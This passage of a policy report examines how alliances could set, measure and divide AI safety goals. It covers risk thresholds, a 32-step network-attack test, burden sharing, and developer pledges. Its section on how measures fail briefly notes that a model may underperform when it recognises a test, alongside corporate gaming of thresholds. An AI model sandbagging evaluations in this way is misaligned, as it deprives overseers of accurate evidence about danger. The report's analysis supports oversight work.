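The five-hour figure in the containment example comes from the scenario, so planners have a reason for it and will know to change it if models learn to copy themselves faster. The weakness is that planners choose the scenario. A government with a slow response team could assume that the model copies itself slowly and set a goal the team can already meet.

Planners can instead start from the best current performance. If the fastest member takes nine hours, the alliance could ask everyone to match that time. No member could call it impossible, but it would still be too slow for the scenario. Anthropic similarly based the level in its jailbreak goal on human performance.

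The method is riskier when a developer uses it to decide how dangerous a model may be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for focusing mainly on how much danger a new model adds to that from existing ones, because this can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. If each model may be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the eighth successor can be more than twice as dangerous as the original without breaking the rule. A fixed baseline avoids this. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

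*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) rejects average human performance as a standard for systems on which lives depend, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. A system that makes fewer mistakes than a person might still make much worse ones.

The most principled basis for setting a level is the amount of risk that society accepts. US aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flight. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the research group SaferAI (2025),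 says that regulators should set the limit. Until they do, it recommends that developers state their own limits openly, since they already set them implicitly when they choose their safeguards.

Goemans and colleagues decline to use a numerical limit because nobody can yet reliably evaluate whether a frontier model meets one, and a number would look more rigorous than the evidence justifies. They are right that the evidence is limited. Aviation engineers have records of millions of flights and can test a part until it breaks, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

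*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given harm may be, from a capability threshold, which is a level of model capability that calls for more safeguards. It suggests using a rough risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold, which testers can check.

For response times, an alliance should probably base its final target on the scenario and use the best current performance as an interim target, such as nine hours by 2027 and five by 2028. Accepted risk is more useful for deciding how strong a developer's safeguards should be.

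### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

SaferAI proposes setting goals in pairs. A "key risk indicator" measures the danger, for example with a test of a model's hacking skill. A "key control indicator" measures the strength of the safeguards, for example by counting the conversations that get past them each month. In SaferAI's invented example, if a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, its weights must be protected at level 3 of a security scale. This is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year.

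Any two of the danger, the safeguard and the accepted risk determine the third. Suppose a government accepts a 1 percent yearly chance of such an attack, and experts think that free public access to a certain model would make the chance 20 percent. The safeguards must then cut the chance by a factor of 20. If the next model would raise it to 40 percent, they must cut it by a factor of 40. If the developer couldn't achieve that, SaferAI would have it stop development.

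If-then commitments already take this form, but usually without numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks and found that many did not explicitly link a model's abilities to real-world harm. A reader of such a framework can see what the company will do but not how much risk would remain.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to a model as skilled at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos would add $67.9 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. To keep the added losses below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows, through measures such as vetting customers and blocking jailbreaks.

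Those figures are very rough. Anterola and colleagues scaled everything to an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe most of their other inputs as their own assumptions. Almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other mass crimes. Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the estimate doesn't account for that defense. The same calculation produces almost $50 billion for a model that never completes their main test of hacking skill, so a regulator can't use it to decide which models to worry about. The calculation does turn "trusted access" into a claim that an auditor could check, because a company that says it admits only trustworthy customers would have to show how often impostors get through.

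### Danger thresholds that do not match

To pair dangers with safeguards across several developers, an alliance would first need them to measure the same danger. Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds in force at three leading developers and found that the developers did not measure the same danger. For cyberattacks and weapons, the table gives the lower threshold when a developer has more than one. For AI research, it gives the threshold for the speed of progress.

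| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important vulnerabilities |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons that could be catastrophic | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating known threats |
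| Faster AI research | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research | AI progress accelerates "substantially" from historical rates | A generation of improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |

Google DeepMind measures harm from cyberattacks and OpenAI measures skill at them, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Developers word their weapons thresholds more similarly, but Anthropic has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower one. It has also said that its higher threshold, for novel weapons, would already cover many models if read literally, and that it will probably rewrite the text. In 2025 several developers reported that a new model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

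These differences had consequences in April 2026, when testers gave two new models a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos finished it in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy required no response. Anthropic had put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks and then, in February, dropped the subject from the policy. It could still add safeguards voluntarily, but it had made no commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

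Anthropic was reluctant to fix such a threshold. Its earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), explained that by the time models had these skills, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, perhaps because defenders could use the same skills. This is a reasonable argument against fixing the response years ahead, but a poor one against agreeing on what to measure.

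Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all developers. Developers would add safeguards once a model's success rate on the 32-step attack was distinguishable from zero. Testers would set the number of attempts beforehand and allow 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. The standard needs to specify a token budget because models get further when they can process more text.

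Testers would calculate a range of plausible success rates and act only if the bottom of the range was above zero, to avoid acting on one lucky run. For two successes in ten attempts, the range is about 3 to 56 percent. But with the formula they chose, the bottom of the range is above zero after any success, so a single lucky run would still trigger the rule. Ten attempts are also too few to conclude that a model lacks the capability. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all ten attempts in about 60 percent of tests. With 60 attempts per test, it would fail every attempt in only about 5 percent of tests.

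Measurable goals are harder to write for biological weapons, because no available test is at once reliable across companies, still difficult for current models and broad enough to cover a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues therefore set no minimum for them. For AI research, they found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are nearly equivalent. Anthropic's is AI advancing at twice its normal speed for a year, which adds 12 months of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal speed for "several months", which also adds 12 months if "several" means three, but 16 if it means four.

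They suggest a shared threshold of five times the normal speed over at least three months, measured with an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points a year on its version of the index before AI began to contribute much. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos, they gained 16 points in 134 days, or almost 44 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier rate, so Mythos did not cross the threshold.

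### Whether preparedness scores predict performance

Health officials had scored countries' readiness for epidemics for several years before COVID-19 tested those scores. In the World Health Organization's voluntary Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a country works with outside experts to assess itself in 19 areas, from laboratories to emergency response. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index uses 140 questions to score 195 countries. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100.

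Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both scores with how soon countries detected their first COVID-19 case and how many people had died by July 2020. Among the 26 countries that had found imported cases by 20 February, the number of infected travellers likely to have arrived from China explained about a third of the variation in detection time. That rose to 63 percent when the researchers left out Nepal, which found a case early despite relatively few such travellers. The preparedness scores explained little more of the variation. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million people, though the correlations were weak, at 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. Neither score predicted deaths once the researchers allowed for other differences between countries.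 In that analysis, each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher.

Countries that test widely also record more of their deaths, so this result is less damning than it looks. Ledesma and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, which compared countries of similar income 300 days after each country's first case. A 10 percent higher score on the index was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths. When they included estimates of unreported deaths, the same difference in score was associated with 7 percent fewer deaths, and when they also adjusted for age, with 10 percent fewer. Even the last result is uncertain, with a plausible range from no reduction to nearly 20 percent. The JEE's detection score was more strongly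 linked to lower death rates.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative had a connection to that research team, so it matters that other researchers reached similar conclusions. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed most of the paradox to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in developed countries. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship also changed over time. In major European Union countries and Britain, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52), but there was no relationship by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (−0.55).

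A harder objection is that the index may mostly measure wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied excess deaths in 59 countries. Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, so they don't depend on testing for the virus. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the team separated advanced from emerging economies, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant, though splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect. The team used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after the pandemic had begun, so this was not a pure test of prediction. Of the index's six parts, only early detection and the general risk environment had a clear link with fewer excess deaths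 in 2021.

Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores may be better at predicting familiar problems. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* (2024) found that the scores did little to predict COVID-19 deaths in 96 countries, but that higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases.

The scores were probably more informative than they seemed in 2020, but no government could have relied on them to predict whether it would cope. An overall AI preparedness score would probably have the same problem, because rich countries with competent officials would score well whatever they had done about AI. Separate results for each safety capability would be more useful, especially for detection. Reviewers should also decide before an incident how they will allow for differences in exposure and reporting. Otherwise, the country that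 hosts the most data centres and reports the most honestly will appear the worst prepared.

### How measures stop working

The JEE's designers meant it to help each country follow its own progress, but Haider and colleagues note that politicians used it to compare their countries with neighbours and rivals. A country that expects to be ranked has less reason to admit a weakness. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it.

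The proposed threshold for faster AI research shows how easily this could happen. It depends on the time between a company's releases, so a company could avoid crossing it by delaying a release, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. If a new model gains 25 points on the index 100 days after its predecessor, the rate is 91 points a year, more than five times Anthropic's earlier rate. If the company holds the same model back for 20 more days, the rate falls to 76 points a year, below the threshold, even though the company may already be using the model internally. An auditor could prevent this by dating the model from the end of its training.

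The clearest sign of gaming is a gap between results on announced and surprise tests. If a response team always succeeds in its scheduled weekday exercise but fails an unannounced one on a Sunday, the scheduled result means little. Reviewers should also look for results that cluster just inside a limit, definitions that change shortly before a measurement, and incidents that a company has started to call "outages". None of these is proof of gaming. For example, in Anthropic's trials, experts with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well on biological protocols as those without it. With Opus 4.5 they scored 1.97 times as well, just under the company's warning level of 2, and the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials had so few participants that these results could all be due to chance, and a model may also underperform when it recognises a test. A larger trial would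 be a sensible response to such a result.

A benchmark can also fail without anyone gaming it, because models become too capable for it. The hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its example of a 60 percent threshold had become too easy by July 2026, when the best models scored about 93 percent. One set of questions about making biological weapons was partly saturated in August 2024, meaning that models' scores were approaching the maximum. A year later, GPT-5 had saturated all five stages. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the 32-step network attack in none of its ten attempts in February 2026, while Mythos completed it in six of ten in April.

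Planners can tell that a test is nearing saturation when scores bunch near the maximum, when a much stronger model scores barely higher than a weaker one, or when most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions. A saturated test does not show that the danger has reached its maximum. For example, models had mastered the written questions about biological weapons while trials covering more of the process still gave mixed results.

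A goal should name the ability that matters and leave the choice of test to an annex that reviewers can update. For example, a testing institute's goal might be to determine whether a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The annex would name the current test and a harder one to replace it once any model scores above, say, 80 percent. The institute should run both tests on the same models for at least one round, so that reviewers can tell a change in the models from a change in the test.

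## Dividing the goals among states and developers

Once a group has agreed on its requirements, the next step is to divide them among its members. NATO aims to match each ally's share to its resources, but allies that choose their own contributions tend to provide too little in total, and the largest provides more than its share. Governments that weigh only their own countries' costs and benefits will produce this result, even without laziness or bad faith.

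### Why allies provide too little

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) starts from the idea that an alliance produces a public good. Every member benefits whether or not it has paid, and protecting one more member costs little. AI test results are similar. If one state finds that a new model can help people make a dangerous virus, it can warn its allies at almost no cost.

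Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which differ in how much they value protection. Suppose the two countries need people to test AI models, and each tester costs c = $200,000 a year. When Q testers are already at work, one more is worth v/Q to a country, so each adds less than the one before. Let v be $40 million for Big Atlantis and $20 million for Little Atlantis. The formula and all the figures are invented.

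A country on its own hires until the next tester is worth exactly what he or she costs:

v/Q = c, so Q = v/c

Big Atlantis would therefore hire 200 testers and Little Atlantis 100. If they become allies and share all their results, Big Atlantis still wants 200, but Little Atlantis hires nobody because it gets the work of those 200 for free and wanted only 100.

The best total for the two together depends on what a tester is worth to both of them:

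($40 million + $20 million)/Q = $200,000, so Q = 300

With 200 testers, one more would be worth $200,000 to Big Atlantis and $100,000 to Little Atlantis, or $300,000 in all. That is more than the cost, but neither country gains by hiring another tester, because it would pay the full cost and get only part of the benefit.

The solution is to share the cost of each additional tester in the same proportions as the benefit. If Big Atlantis pays two-thirds of the cost, about $133,000 per tester, and Little Atlantis pays the other third, about $67,000, both want 300 testers.

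Olson and Zeckhauser expected real allies to free-ride less completely than Little Atlantis does, and their data fit that. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its gross national product on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Across 14 NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be an exact match. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but a 7.7 percent share, and it was using troops to suppress an independence movement in Angola. Allies with private reasons to spend contribute more, so an alliance can gain from some differences of purpose among its members.

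NATO did share the costs of its common pipelines and supply depots by agreed percentages. There the pattern reversed, and smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income than bigger ones. Cost sharing was probably not the only reason, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries.

*Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future* (Runje and Kotarski, 2026) reviews studies that found a weaker link between size and spending after 1967, when NATO began to rely more on conventional forces. An American nuclear threat could protect every ally at once, but a tank brigade in Norway cannot also defend Turkey, so each ally had more reason to pay for its own conventional forces. But free riding continued. *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020* (Kim and Sandler, 2024) found that allies reduced their security spending when others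 raised theirs, even after counting foreign aid and UN peacekeeping.

The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, points out that Washington's renewed commitment to defend its European allies in 2022 gave them a reason to free-ride, but that for many of them the Russian threat outweighed it.

Any number of states can use the same AI test results, which makes them more like the nuclear threat than the tank brigade. A team that contains runaway models is more like the brigade, since it can't attend two incidents at once. Free riding should therefore be worse for testing and research than for incident response. A group could discourage it by giving results only to members that pay, but other countries would then be less prepared for a danger that could spread beyond their borders.

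### Three ways in which contributions combine

In the Atlantis example, one country's testers can replace the other's. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that many public goods work differently. Suppose three members contribute 9, 5 and 2 units of effort.

| How contributions combine | What the group gets | AI safety example | Who should get the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
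| Sum | 9 + 5 + 2 = 16 | Staff to test models | Every member, in agreed shares |
| Weakest member | 2 | Protection of model weights from theft | Every developer with a dangerous model, at the same minimum level |
| Best member | 9 | The science of evaluation | A few strong teams, paid for by everyone |

States with more testing staff between them can test more, at least if they agree on who tests what. When two institutes run the same test on the same model, the second confirms the first's result but doesn't test anything new.

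Protection against theft depends mainly on the developer with the weakest security, because a thief who wants a frontier model can target that developer. Dividing this requirement by national income makes no sense, because a country with no frontier developer has no weights to protect, and a small developer with a dangerous model needs the same security as a large one.

Hirshleifer showed that members of a group come closer to providing enough of a public good when the weakest member sets the level for everyone, and fall further short when only the best contribution counts. In the weakest-member case, members can't rely on others' care to make up for their own carelessness. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported these predictions.

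Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models computer security in a group whose members see no point in being careful if they expect the others to be careless. The group can therefore settle at any level of care from zero up to what its least motivated member would choose. An agreed minimum gives everyone the same level to aim for. Varian also shows that making members pay for a failure only if they fell below the minimum can lead them to meet it.

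Even the highest level that developers would choose for themselves may be too low for AI. The theory's encouraging results assume that the members bear all the loss, but a stolen model could hurt millions of people with no connection to the developer. The states should therefore set the minimum, with technical advice from the developers.

The science of evaluation is closer to the best-member case. If one team invents a reliable test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, every institute can use it, and ten mediocre tests would not replace it. Each state is therefore tempted to wait for another to do the research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint safety project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The project would have its own computing power and engineers, and agreements with developers would give it access to their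 models. A group should probably still fund two or three competing teams, because nobody knows which will succeed.

Some requirements fall into more than one category. Only one developer has to work out how to build a data centre that can resist a hostile state's spies, but every developer has to build one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025) notes that AI companies face very similar and expensive security problems, and asks the US government for limited exemptions from competition law so that they can work on them together. A plan could set an early goal for the design, with shared funding, and a later goal for each developer to put it into use.

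### Dividing 600 tester-years

Suppose States A, B and C need 600 tester-years of work, where a tester-year is one trained person working for a year. They could divide the work in proportion to the size of their economies or to their shares of the computing power used for frontier AI.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Tester-years, by GDP | 360 | 180 | 60 |
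| Share of frontier computing power | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Tester-years, by computing power | 540 | 48 | 12 |

These shares are invented, but real computing power is almost as concentrated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage* reports more recent Epoch AI estimates that the United States received about 72 percent of the computing power chipmakers supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10 percent.

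The argument for dividing the goals by GDP is that richer states can afford more and have more to lose. Dividing them by computing power follows the principle that whoever creates a danger and profits from it should pay to control it. Citizens of State C might reasonably ask why they should pay for 60 testers when State A's companies build nearly all the models.

But computing power is an imperfect measure of responsibility. A data centre in State A may belong to a company from State B and serve customers in State C. The shares also change quickly. The American share of new computing power was between 60 and 63 percent each year from 2022 to 2024, then about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. If the plan required 600 tester-years in total, the rise from 72 to 78 percent alone would add 36 to the American share, and a state can't hire and train people that quickly.

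Olson and Zeckhauser's model can help predict which division the members would willingly keep to, though they warn that it can't show what any country ought to pay. Suppose that the benefits of testing follow GDP, that the value of each extra tester falls as described earlier, and that 600 testers is the best total for the group. Under the division by computing power, State A pays 90 percent of the cost of each tester and gets 60 percent of the benefit, so it would want 600 × 60/90 = 400 testers. State B, which pays 8 percent and gets 30 percent, would want 2,250, and State C would want 3,000. The three would therefore argue about the total every year. If they divided the cost in proportion to GDP, all three would want 600.

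The answer depends on how the benefits are divided. If testing mainly protected the developers' own business, for example, most of the benefit would go to State A, and it might willingly pay 90 percent.

Dividing by GDP also makes the group less dependent on one member. If State A left, the others would still have 240 tester-years, compared with 60 under the other division. That matters because the largest member may put its own interests first, as the United States did in September when it kept British testers away from new American models.

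State C's 12 testers would be of limited use, since covering hacking, biology and loss of control would leave four people for each. Even with 60, it would do better to specialise in one field and rely on its partners for the rest. State B might be unable to find 180 qualified people. In Varian's model, the member that cares most about a shared good often ends up providing it even when another could do so more cheaply, which suggests letting one state pay for work that another does. State B could pay for some testers at State A's institute, though it would then learn less and be less independent.

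A combination seems best. The states could divide 400 tester-years by GDP, which gives 240, 120 and 40. Developers could pay for the other 200 through a fee based on the computing power they use. If that use follows the national shares, companies in the three states would pay for 180, 16 and 4. The public institutes should hire all the testers, so that developers don't choose who tests them. This arrangement charges the industry for some of the danger it creates and leaves State A's taxpayers with a bill they might accept, but it requires a way to make developers pay.

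### A small coalition and two wider circles

The division of work also depends on who is in the group. Zelikow and colleagues propose three overlapping circles, each with a different purpose.

The smallest is their Coalition for AI Defense, which would do the secret and dangerous work on hostile uses of AI. They would start with the American and British institutes and add other allies according to what each could contribute. They would not admit every member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) simply because the alliance already exists. They would leave the regulation of companies to each national government.

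A wider group would include the countries that supply AI hardware. Outside China, the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply chain. The chain has severe bottlenecks, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A suppliers' group could offer other countries the benefits of safe AI if they agreed to regulate AI at home, and could restrict chip exports to those that broke the agreement. The idea comes from Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up military uses. Zelikow and colleagues think a suppliers' group is worth considering but do not yet endorse it, because governments still have to settle their own relations with AI companies.

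The widest circle would share scientific knowledge. Its main institution would be the panel that writes the International AI Safety Report, in which China already takes part. Zelikow and colleagues compare it to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. They worry that the panel would become slow and open to political pressure if it moved fully into the United Nations.

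They distrust arms control as a model, mainly because companies control the technology and governments had not yet worked out how an enemy might use it. In their view, a treaty dividing countries into those allowed to have advanced AI and those not allowed would be premature. They also find the record of universal agreements discouraging for biological and chemical weapons and mixed for nuclear non-proliferation. The successful agreements required rivals to understand each other's strategic needs and agree on how to check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first one, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

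These are strong arguments against waiting for a worldwide treaty that limits AI, since eighteen years is far longer than anyone can plan for the technology. They are weaker arguments against modest cooperation, because two rivals can use the same method to test their own models without inspecting each other's laboratories or agreeing on what each may have.

### Whether to include China

A narrow group of states can move faster and share more than a broad one. Its members already exchange intelligence. Tests that show exactly how a model helps with a biological weapon are risky to share widely, because they are also partial guides to making one. Members would also be reluctant to describe their security measures to China in detail, because those measures are meant partly to stop Chinese spies.

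The argument for including China is that AI risks cross borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that checking compliance will probably need international cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that a few serious incidents in any country could turn people against the technology worldwide, and suggests that rivals cooperate on some risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification methods.

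*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticises export controls and "technological blockades" and proposes that the UN's scientific panel on AI take a guiding role in explaining the science to the world. It treats "People-Centered and AI for Good" as a foundation that all countries can share. They probably can, but the slogan gives planners nothing to measure, and the proposal would not help a group decide who should test which model by when.

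The case for including China differs across Hirshleifer's three categories. A narrow group can pool its testing staff without China, especially as its members need permission from developers that are mostly American. It can also develop better evaluation methods and publish those that would not help an attacker. Keeping ordinary test methods from Chinese developers would only make their models less safe.

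Security against theft is harder to manage without China. If a Chinese developer has a model as dangerous as the best American ones, criminals can steal it from that developer, however well the members of a Western plan protect their own models. Zelikow and colleagues warned in 2024 that the best model with published weights might be Chinese, and criminals could download such a model without having to steal it.

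In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would test frontier models from any country, Business Standard reports. It could cover Chinese models without Chinese membership. Testing would be voluntary at first and take place up to 30 days before release. Testers can already examine a Chinese model once its weights are public, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. However, a Chinese developer probably has little reason to hand over an unreleased model to a body led by its country's main rival.

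Zelikow and colleagues would keep China out of the defence coalition but welcome it to the scientific panel and, if it sets up an AI safety institute, to the suppliers' group. China is unlikely to join the suppliers' group while the United States restricts chip exports to it, because the group might enforce its own rules by restricting chip exports.

China and the Western group could more realistically start by separately adopting the same few minimum standards, such as those for protecting model weights and reporting serious incidents. Each side would set goals for its own developers. This would be weaker than a joint plan because neither side could fully check the other's progress, but it would at least establish what each had promised.

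### What the institutes' network divides

The existing group closest to this work is the institutes' own International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and does not include China.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide covers tests that a computer can grade. It advises outside organisations that test models to decide what a test is for before choosing one, score every model by the same criteria, and make a real effort to bring out a model's best performance.

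States need this kind of agreement before they can divide up testing. For State A to rely on State B's test of a model's hacking skill, both have to accept the method. But the guide omits much of what a plan for frontier AI would need, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, trials of how much a model helps people, and how to interpret results. It also leaves to other publications most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

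The members divide some of the writing. Singapore's institute published a paper on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, Canada's published one on how much evaluators should disclose, and France's published one on what to test first when money is short. The American institute had already drafted guidance on automated tests, and the network built on it. This is how a best-member good should work, with one institute doing most of the job and the others adapting the result.

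The network's published work does not divide goals among its members. It assigns no member a number of models to test, a field to cover or a date to meet. Members also have their own aims. NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, said in February that the institute would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

The papers suggest a modest first step. Each institute could take responsibility for one kind of test, with a date by which the other nine should be able to run it and get the same result. This goal would be measurable, and even a small institute could meet it without access to an unreleased model.

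## Getting developers to accept the goals

Governments can give goals to their own testing institutes, but private developers would have to meet many of the most important ones, such as protecting model weights or holding back a model until testers have finished with it. Governments can seek voluntary pledges, write technical best practice together with the industry, offer contracts and other support, or impose legal duties. Pledges are the quickest option and can work for goals that developers can meet with little sacrifice. A goal that could drive away a developer's customers probably needs a law that also applies to its rivals.

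### The cost of acting alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's main safety policy committed it to stop training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The version published that month separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

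Suppose that developers X and Y could each spend two extra months testing a new model. The table gives invented changes in profit, in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing immediately.

| | Y delays | Y releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **X delays** | X loses 100, Y loses 100 | X loses 600, Y gains 400 |
| **X releases at once** | X gains 400, Y loses 600 | No change |

Company X is better off releasing its model at once whatever company Y does, by $500 million if Y delays and by $600 million if Y releases. The same is true of Y, so both release, even if each would gladly give up $100 million to have both models properly tested. A pledge to delay helps only if each company trusts the other to keep it.

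A law can make cheating unprofitable, but the fine has to be large. If Y obeys the law and regulators catch half of all breaches, X's fine must exceed $1 billion, because a 50% chance of paying $1 billion only cancels out the $500 million gain from cheating.

The new policy is at least more honest, if Anthropic would never have stopped while its rivals moved ahead. It also gives legislators a list of measures to start from. But the old promise mattered most when rivals were moving fast, which is when Anthropic now says it should not have to act alone. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody takes the strictest measures. The change also shows how easily a company can rewrite a pledge that has become burdensome.

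The best defence of the policy depends on Anthropic pressing for the industry-wide measures to become law, which it has done to some extent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

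### Voluntary pledges

Developers accepted three sets of commitments in the last four months of 2026. Violations would be much easier to detect for some sets than for others.

| Pledge | Measures | Dates | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September) | Whether a company has controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee, but not how well the controls must work | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added in December | An outside auditor, whom the company chooses and who reports to its board |
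| Paris Call (November) | Whether a company admits outside evaluators, reports serious incidents and can interrupt its models, with no levels | None | Outside evaluation, and a public repository for results that are not sensitive |
| Dumfries House Principles (December) | None | None | None |

On 3 December officials met with the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines for the Joint Commitment, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should have announced how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet.

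Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to settle whether its controls are "robust", the word in the text quoted in *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* (Tom's Hardware), because the accord doesn't say who decides. The committee is also a weak check at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the board.

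LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that broadly welcomes the accord, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise, since the agency polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December would be far easier to enforce than a promise of robust controls. But the threat of punishment also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

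Six countries and ten companies backed the Paris Call at first. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that did not. The call's most useful promise for a planner is to publish evaluation results in a standard format, which would let reviewers compare developers. ABC Color reports that the evaluations should pay particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said there was nothing wrong with the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

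The Dumfries principles state that "technical power confers no right to govern", and they call for international agreement on red lines such as AI that replicates itself. Reports differ on whether companies formally signed them. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that none did, though the companies helped write them. Whether they signed makes little practical difference, because the principles include no reporting requirement. Their value may be diplomatic. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and the companies have now endorsed some of its likely themes.

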